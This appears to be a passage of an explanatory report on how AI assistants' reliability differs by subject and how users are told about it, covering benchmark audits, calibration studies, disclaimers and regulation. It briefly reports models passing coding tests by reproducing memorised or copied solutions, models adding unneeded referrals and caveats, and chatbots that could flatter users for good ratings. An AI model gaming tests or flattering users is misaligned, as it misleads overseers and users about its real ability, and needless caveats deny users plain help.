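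Nine cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Zhou and colleagues found errors on questions that look easy, whereas a doctor would probably expect trouble with a case this ambiguous. The nine cases still suggest that higher overall accuracy can make the problem less visible, because a few failures hardly affect an average close to 100%.

### Errors in coding tests

In 2026 OpenAI published audits of two leading coding tests and stopped recommending both, even though programming should be one of the easiest domains to label, because a computer can run the code and check the result.

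SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from the public records of open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and has to fix the code. It passes if the new code passes automated checks that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the checks required details that weren't in the description. One problem required a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution with a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the checks covered features that weren't in the description.

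The 59.4% figure applies to problems selected because a model often failed them. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full set, but the 362 problems that the audit didn't cover may include more.

These flaws make scores too low, but training on the test material can make them too high. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain test problems or their official solutions, sometimes word for word, evidently because the material was in their training data. A model that has seen the solution may pass without being able to solve a similar problem for a user.

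OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In its second audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks were broken. Using investigations by AI agents, a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and engineers identified 249 in a separate review. OpenAI found overly strict checks, vague instructions, and checks so lax that an incomplete solution could pass.

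The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range doesn't count lax checks, so it may be compatible with OpenAI's estimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

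If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all the tasks could have an accuracy anywhere from 72% to 100% on the sound ones. It would be 72% if the model passed every broken task, and 100% if it passed only about a third of them. By comparison, the ordinary margin of error with 731 tasks would be only about 3 points.

These tests involve changes to large existing programs, so even a perfect score would be of limited use to the woman with the spreadsheet. A model that fails a fifth of the tasks might still sort her dates correctly nearly every time.

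### Advice without an agreed right answer

A programmer can fix a faulty check of an AI's answers, but a question such as whether to leave a job or how to reconcile with a brother may have no right answer to score the advice against. Developers can still measure things other than correctness.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Whether experienced advisers would give or approve the same advice | Errors that experts share, and good advice that most of them reject |
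| Later outcomes | What happened to people who followed the advice | What would have happened if they hadn't |
| User satisfaction | Whether people found the answer clear, helpful or kind | Harm that appears later, and flattery that people enjoy |

Expert agreement is the most practical of the three. OpenAI mentions one such test, GDPval, in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. But an agreement rate isn't an accuracy rate. Suppose two experienced counsellors choose the same advice in 75% of cases. If an assistant also agrees with each of them in 75% of cases, it agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. Labelling it "75% accurate" would wrongly suggest that a quarter of its advice was bad.

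Outcomes are closer to what people care about, but they have to be compared with what would have happened without the advice. If 70 of 100 tenants who followed the assistant's advice got their deposits back, and 65 would have got them back anyway, the advice helped only 5 of them. Researchers could estimate the difference by giving the advice to a random half of a group of tenants. The results of advice about a career or a marriage might take years to appear, and by then the developer would have replaced the model.

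Satisfaction ratings are cheap and quick to collect, but a chatbot could score very well on them by flattering its users. They suit a label such as "most users found this helpful", as long as nobody presents the label as a measure of accuracy.

If nobody has made any of these measurements for a domain, the accurate label is "not measured". "Low" should mean that someone tested the system and found it often wrong, which gives users a reason to go elsewhere. Without a measurement, users must rely on their own guess about the assistant, which may come from how well it handled a different task, such as a spreadsheet. Labeling untested domains "low" might lead people to reject good advice, while leaving them unlabeled might lead people to assume they had passed their tests, as many participants assumed about headlines without a stamp.

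### Calibration can fail in every domain and look perfect overall

Testing every domain takes so much work that using the model's own confidence is an attractive alternative. If an assistant's "80% sure" meant the same thing in code, law and medicine, developers wouldn't need to draw boundaries between domains. Each answer would come with its own confidence figure, which would be lower in weak domains.

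Researchers often test this with *expected calibration error*. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps according to the size of the groups:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here *n* is the total number of answers and *n*ₘ is the number in group *m*. A score of 0 means the assistant is perfectly calibrated on average, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, an assistant that states 80% confidence in 100 coding answers and 100 legal ones, and gets 95 and 65 of them right, scores 0. To detect this, a developer has to measure calibration separately in each domain, which still requires graded answers from each one.

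*OmniMed-Jev* (2026), which reviews work on medical models that handle both images and text, reports the same two dangers. Calibration gets worse when cases differ from those in training, and an average error can hide individual cases where confidence is badly wrong.

Calibration can vary a lot even among similar questions. Tao and colleagues tested several models on three collections of short factual questions. They converted each model's hedges into numbers with a small program trained to imitate how people rate such phrases, so the results show roughly how well calibrated a reader would find the words. The table gives GPT-5-mini's calibration error, excluding questions it declined to answer.

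| Source of the confidence estimate | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of an ordinary answer | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Wording when told to hedge if unsure | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Instructing the model to hedge made its confidence more accurate. Comparing repeated answers to the same question worked better still, though it takes more computation because the model has to answer several times. But with all three methods, confidence was much less accurate on SimpleQA, the hardest collection for this model, where people would most need a warning.

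### Whether the words have a stable meaning

A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still be informative if it used the word consistently. A developer could then translate its phrases into percentages. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, using 11 collections of questions.

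They estimated a model's internal confidence in a statement by asking the same question repeatedly and calculating the share of new answers that did not contradict it. If 7 out of 10 new answers do not contradict "the limit is 30 days", the internal confidence is 70%. They then averaged this figure over all the sentences in which the model used a particular phrase, such as "I think", and checked how well that average predicted the model's internal confidence in new sentences with the same phrase.

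The prediction was off by an average of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, when the new sentences came from the same collection of questions, and by 12 to 29 points when they came from a different one. For GPT-5, the error rose from 11 points to 26. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with its error rising from 8 points to 12, but this may be partly because its phrases hardly differed in meaning. If a model uses "perhaps" and "very likely" at nearly the same internal confidence, the translation carries over easily to a different collection, but readers learn little from which phrase it uses.

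Most models ranked their phrases similarly across collections, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the average rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A developer might therefore do better to show users two levels of confidence than a fine scale of phrases.

People may also understand the words differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected people's numerical interpretations of 115 phrases from earlier psychological research. They then calculated which number for each phrase would best predict whether a model's answer was right. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, now an old model, on a set of science questions.

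| Phrase | Value that best fits GPT-4o's answers | People's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 68% | 92% |
| "I think" | 71% | 63% |
| "very likely" | 36% | 85% |
| "likely" | 0% | 66% |

The mismatch is large, and "I think" was even a better sign of a right answer than "very likely". The exact values are much less certain, because Duan and colleagues fitted them to 300 questions from each collection and acknowledge that rare phrases give unstable results. A value of 0% for "likely" probably reflects only a few answers.

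In their results with the fitted values, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.22 on one collection of mathematics problems, 0.05 on another and 0.13 on medical questions. The errors on the two mathematics collections differed more from each other than either did from the error on medical questions, so "mathematics" would be a poor category for a statement about calibration.

A standard statistical correction reduced all three errors to about 0.05 or less. But the researchers fitted it with graded answers from the same collection, so it needed an answer key, as a label does. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies whether a correction fitted in one domain works in another, specifically for models that grade other models' answers, and notes that earlier work on such graders had not tested this.

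### Training models to express their confidence

Training can bring a model's wording much closer to its internal confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of several thousand factual questions and measured how much the answers agreed. They added a matching hedge to each answer, such as "likely" for agreement between 55% and 70%, and trained the model on the hedged answers. On a scale where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to internal confidence and 1 is a perfect match, their better method raised three models' scores from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79.

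The improvement carried over to two other collections of factual questions, where the one model tested scored 0.76 and 0.77. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that these collections are not strictly a different domain.

A later method seems to generalize more widely. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, rewarded models for stating confidence figures that matched the consistency of their answers. Among answers that did well on this, they gave extra weight to those where the model also accurately predicted how close the match would be. They trained on 2,000 factual questions and tested on ten sets of questions, including mathematics problems. On a revised version of the scale, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Both trained models scored above 0.8 on every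 set. GPT-5 averaged 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with instructions designed to help them.

This is good evidence that a small model can learn to report its internal confidence across several domains. But internal confidence here means how often the model gives the same answer, and that answer can be wrong. If it gives the same wrong deadline for returning a deposit ten times out of ten, it will get a perfect score for stating that deadline without a hedge.

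Users need a model's confidence to match the truth. The researchers measured this with a Brier score, the average squared gap between internal confidence and the truth, where lower is better. A model that was 50% confident in everything would score 0.25. After training, the Llama model scored 0.26, despite its high score for matching words to confidence. Qwen3-8B did better, at 0.19. Training a model to report its consistency only helps users if its errors are inconsistent.

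Training a model on a domain's texts doesn't guarantee that its confidence will be more reliable in that domain. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a medically trained version of Llama 3.1 with the general one on two tasks involving jargon. The general model was more accurate on both, and the medical version's answers were least trustworthy when its confidence was high. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a medical model had an average calibration error of 44% on questions about medical images, compared with 28% for a general model. The medical model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. These two models differed in more than their medical training, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training caused the difference. It is still a good reason not to treat the word "medical" in a product's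 name as a reliability label.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with set answers. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) points out that such tests carry over imperfectly to tasks where the right label is a matter of judgment. To check whether "80% sure" is well calibrated for personal advice, someone must first decide what would make the advice right.

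### Detecting questions unlike those in the tests

Even a good label or a well-calibrated model needs a way to recognise questions that its tests didn't cover. One of the simplest methods uses *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The model reads the question one word or part of a word at a time and gives a probability to each piece based on those before it. For a text of *N* pieces with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*,

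$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

If a model assigns three pieces of text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely options each time. The developer calculates the perplexity of many familiar texts, picks a threshold that most of them fall below, and shows an alert when a question's perplexity exceeds it.

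*AP-OOD* (2026) compared perplexity with other detectors on a small language model. It scored them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar text as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | AP-OOD's new method |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 99% | 99% |
| Covid | 90% | 92% |
| Clinical | 86% | 86% |
| 4Chan | 65% | 88% |
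| Reports | 48% | 68% |
| Average | 78% | 87% |

An average of 87% is too low for a dependable alert. When the threshold was set to classify 95% of one kind of text (familiar or unfamiliar) correctly, the new method misclassified an average of 56% of the other kind. Users would either miss many necessary warnings or see many false alarms. These figures are only a rough guide to how well the methods would work in a product, because the model had 160 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and assistants run on far larger models.

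The differences between rows also suggest that the alert may respond to unusual wording rather than to situations the tests didn't cover. Tweets may be easy to detect because they differ from other writing, whereas reports can resemble ordinary prose. The woman's question about a flat sold during her tenancy uses ordinary words, so its perplexity could be low even if no test question covered that situation. A routine question with several spelling mistakes could set off the alert.

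Researchers often test detectors on bigger differences than the one between an unusual tenancy question and the rest of a tested legal domain. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) treats a move from general science questions to law or medicine as a large shift, and a move to another collection of science questions as a small one. The tenancy question is more like the small shift, so a detector that can distinguish law from science may not flag it.

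A developer could instead try to detect wrong answers directly. This is closer to what users want to know, since a question's familiarity doesn't determine whether the model answers it correctly. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts two detectors of unfamiliar cases for this purpose. On questions designed to tempt models into common misconceptions, the adapted detectors performed about as well as other methods that need only one answer from the model. But the developer would again need tenancy questions with known answers to choose a threshold and measure how many errors the detector misses in tenancy law.

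## What are users told about domain limits today?

Developers publish far more about what their models can and can't do than users see while asking a question. The test results are in technical documents on separate web pages, while ChatGPT's standard notice is only that it "can make mistakes". When people ask about their health, most models advise them to see a professional, but few mention that an AI isn't qualified to give medical advice. None of this would show the woman with the spreadsheet that her assistant is more reliable on code than on her deposit.

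### From model cards to system cards

The idea of publishing a model's performance separately for different conditions predates today's chatbots. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that every released model come with a *model card*, a one- or two-page document. In one of the paper's examples, graduate student Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she then helped show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. An overall accuracy figure can hide such errors, so a model card breaks the results down by group and by conditions that matter in the domain.

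A card also lists the uses the developer intended and those that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues modeled the out-of-scope list on warning labels for food and toys, and one of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). Such a list works well for a model with one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. A general assistant answers questions on almost every subject, so a complete list of its weak spots would be far longer than two pages.

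Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would help developers, policymakers and the people a model affects. However, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than those affected people. The evidence about the cards' effects is also about practitioners. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, reports a moderate effect on downloads. People usually download a model to build with it, so this doesn't show whether a card changes how people treat a model's answers.

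Developers of leading models now publish *system cards*, which are much longer and deal mainly with safety. For example, the main safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, cover kinds of harm, such as self-harm and violence, rather than subjects on which people want advice. These tests measure the share of responses that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, so a response that gives the wrong deadline for returning a deposit could still count as compliant.

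OpenAI built these tests from conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Even if the scores appeared in the chat window, users couldn't use them to judge how reliable the model usually is.

The card does have scores for one kind of advice, from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions. These scores come much closer to what a user would want to know. But on September 22 OpenAI revised Astra's scores because it had run the earlier tests with a faulty configuration. A label under each health answer based on the original scores would have been wrong for 19 days.

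Even a correct score measures how the model performs alone, which can be very different from how people perform with it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual methods. The models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, but the result suggests that much can go wrong when people consult a model. A label of "95% accurate" would have led these users to greatly overestimate their own chances of identifying the conditions.

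### How developers describe legal and financial work

Launch announcements are easier to read than system cards, but their purpose is to promote the model. OpenAI calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date" on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. It also quotes Niko Grupen of Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, calling Astra "a significant quality improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks.

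Grupen may be right, but his comparison of two models doesn't give a tenant an error rate. The newer model could be much better than the older one and still often be wrong about deposits. He is also describing work for lawyers, who can check a draft before they use it.

A similar gap exists in finance. In the abstract of its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic names financial analysis among the model's strengths, alongside software engineering and work with long documents. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) opens with gains in coding, computer use, knowledge work, and mathematical and scientific reasoning. A model could analyse a company's accounts very well and still give poor advice to someone deciding whether to pay off a loan or save for retirement. "Finance" covers both, so a reader could easily mistake a strength in one for a strength in the other.

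Blanchard and colleagues point out that a company's marketing can work against its own disclaimer, because people who have heard that a tool is reliable may see less need to check it.

### Notices in the product

The usual notice in the chat itself is a fixed disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. The standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not measurably change how they took its advice. Other disclaimers had some benefit in a few of the experiments described earlier.

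Search engines also give AI answers, often to people who didn't ask for them. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found no "safeguard cues", such as advice to consult a medical professional, in 89.4% of the AI Overviews it examined on baby care and pregnancy.

The figure was slightly higher, at 92.8%, for featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that Google also shows above its results. So the AI summaries were no worse than the older format in this respect. But a featured snippet comes from one identifiable page, such as a hospital's website, so readers can judge the source.

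### The decline of medical disclaimers

Most other studies have tested models directly rather than through a consumer product. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that medical disclaimers have almost disappeared from models' answers. The researchers collected 500 questions that patients commonly search for, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. They put each question to every model three times between February and April 2025.

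They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated that it wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. A suggestion to see a doctor didn't count. The years in the table are the models' release years.

| Year of release | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The low figure for 2025 is convincing because none of the four models (GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) included a disclaimer in more than 2.1% of its answers. The steady decline before that is less certain. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and in 2024 one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. If the nine models from 2024 are weighted equally, the other eight averaged only about 1.3%, so most models had nearly stopped including disclaimers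 by then. Sharma and colleagues report a statistically significant trend of −8.1 points a year, but it is based on the four averages in the table.

They also tested models that can interpret images, using 500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for models released in 2023 to 1.05% for those released in 2025. The 1.05% figure doesn't fit their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs, and a simple average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%. The rate still fell, but probably by much less than they report.

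Some older models added disclaimers more often on some subjects than on others. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication and drug interactions. This difference is hard to justify as a guide to reliability, since a mistake about a drug interaction can be very dangerous. Sharma and colleagues suggest the pattern may reflect a focus on emotionally sensitive subjects, in the models or in the companies' policies.

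Among the image models, those that made more accurate diagnoses tended to include fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). This could be because more accurate models need fewer warnings, or because newer models are both more accurate and less likely to include disclaimers. The correlation compares whole models, so it doesn't show that any model included disclaimers more often for images it was more likely to misdiagnose.

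### Advice to see a professional

Models that have stopped giving disclaimers still refer people to doctors. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) asked four models 227 real questions from online medical consultations in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% indicated that the person should consult a medical professional. The models gave more urgent referrals for more urgent cases.

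This kind of adjustment depends on how serious the case is, not how reliable the answer is. A person with crushing chest pain should go to hospital even if the model is certain to be right about the cause. The researchers judged a third of the questions suitable for self-care or a delayed visit, yet three of the four models still mostly advised people to see a professional. When a referral appears on nearly every answer, it is little different from a fixed disclaimer.

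*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, measured disclaimers and referrals separately. The researchers described 19 mental health cases, each from the point of view of a clinician, a relative and the person concerned. They asked 41 models five questions about each and collected 35,055 answers. Another model classified the answers, and people checked a sample of the classifications.

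Overall, 85% of the answers recommended a professional, while 11% had a disclaimer that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified. The first figure is less certain, since human checkers found such a recommendation in only 74% of the sample, compared with the classifier's 85%. The next table shows the newest model listed from each of the eight developers and covers only questions people asked about their own condition.

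| Model | Recommends a professional | States that it isn't a doctor or isn't qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 76% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 28% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 1% |

Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern by developer or generation. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, the disclaimer appeared in 2% of Qwen-Flash's answers to patients, 91% of Qwen 3.5 Plus's and 4% of Qwen 3.8 Max's. Someone who moved from one version to the next could reasonably conclude that the model had become less qualified and then much more qualified.

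The two audits also report different disclaimer rates for the same model. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its mental health answers in Sharma and colleagues' study, but in only 12% of its answers to patients in Flathers and colleagues' study. Sharma and colleagues used common search questions, while Flathers and colleagues used longer descriptions of particular cases, and OpenAI may also have changed the model between the studies. Disclaimer rates depend heavily on the questions, so comparing rates from different studies is risky.

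Models also changed their advice according to who was asking. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved only one drug for binge-eating disorder, lisdexamfetamine. When asked simply what they would recommend, models mentioned the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians but only 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked about medication, 79% of answers recommended the drug. The models evidently had the information, but patients had to know to ask for it. There can be good reasons to leave a prescription drug to a doctor, but a patient who doesn't know about the omission may take the answer as complete.

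All three research teams sent their questions through the programming interface for software developers. The companies may add instructions or notices in their own apps, so users could see more warnings than these figures suggest. The studies counted phrases in answers and didn't test how readers responded, so they can't show whether the decline in disclaimers made anyone rely on wrong advice more often.

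### What the law requires

The legal rules mostly concern whether people know they are dealing with AI, what information professional users receive, and whether companies make false claims. They don't require companies to give users of a general chatbot an accuracy figure for each subject.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, as Blanchard and colleagues summarise it, requires that users be informed and that AI-generated content be identifiable. This helps people who might otherwise think a person wrote the reply. A tenant who has opened a chatbot already knows it is AI, but she needs to know how good it is at tenancy law.

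Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closer to a reliability label. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Its duties don't apply yet. When they do, providers will have to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The instructions will go to the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, so a rejected applicant would not receive the accuracy figures.

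The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers must explain a model's capabilities and limits to companies that build products with it, and provide technical documentation to regulators on request. Those companies could pass the information on in their products, but users don't receive the documents directly.

In the United States, the FDA's rules for medical devices are specific because they start from a device's intended use. A program for reading chest X-rays must state that purpose in its labelling, so a doctor can see that it doesn't cover mammograms. A general assistant has no such narrow purpose to state. None of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review tested how legal documents like these affect people's reliance.

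American regulators can also act when a company overstates what its product can do. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission issued a final order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 because it had marketed its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer. The order doesn't oblige companies that make no such claim to disclose how often their chatbots get the law wrong.

### Why general notices are common

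General notices are among the easiest measures for an organisation to introduce, according to Blanchard and colleagues. A notice that an AI "can make mistakes" requires no testing and no revision when the model changes, unlike an accuracy figure for legal questions.

Companies may also hope that a disclaimer will protect them if something goes wrong, though Blanchard and colleagues think this protection is limited. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The decision suggests that a company shouldn't count on accurate information elsewhere to excuse a chatbot's wrong answer. It doesn't settle what the developer of a general assistant owes its users, because the case concerned an airline's own service.

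One can reasonably argue against adding more warnings to the answers themselves. A person who asks how long to boil an egg doesn't need a paragraph on food safety, and people who see caveats everywhere may stop reading them. OpenAI reports as an improvement that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats". But the same change could also remove warnings that users need. To find out, a developer would have to count how many of the removed caveats had been on wrong answers.

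Sharma and colleagues argue for the opposite policy. They want a disclaimer on every medical answer, with wording that depends on how serious the case is and how likely the user is to misunderstand. Answers that are nearly always right would still carry a warning.

Blanchard and colleagues favour directing people's attention to the content most likely to be wrong. In their review, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, and more specific information looked promising. They rely partly on Cabrera and colleagues' behavior descriptions, which had a reliable effect on the marked cases in only one of six groups. They also note that none of the studies compared a risky subject with a safer one in the same experiment. The screenshot experiment with gardening, mathematics and medicine made that comparison, but it measured ratings rather than reliance. So the case for specific notices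 currently depends more on the weakness of general ones than on direct evidence.

### Labels modelled on energy ratings

Some researchers have proposed AI labels simple enough for people without technical training. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues showed 16 people prototype labels modelled on the EU's energy ratings for appliances. The labels summarised how well an image-recognition model performed and how much energy and other resources it used.

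Most liked the labels and found them easier to understand than research papers or model cards. Their trust depended partly on who issued the label, and they disagreed about whether developers or an independent body should certify models. This matters for domain labels too, because a developer that grades its own model's legal advice has a reason to choose easy questions.

The interviews can't show how the public would respond. Eleven of the 16 participants had experience building AI models, and only one was a beginner. The researchers asked for opinions and didn't observe anyone using an AI system's answers. Fischer and colleagues also cite one experiment in which trust labels for AI increased trust and another that found no evidence of this effect.

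An energy label helps a shopper choose between washing machines. A similar label for AI could help people choose between assistants, as accuracy figures helped participants choose among ten systems in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues. But the woman with the spreadsheet has already chosen her assistant and uses it for everything. A single grade on its home page would be the same whether she asked about dates or her deposit. To help her, the label would have to show a separate grade for each subject and appear with the answer.
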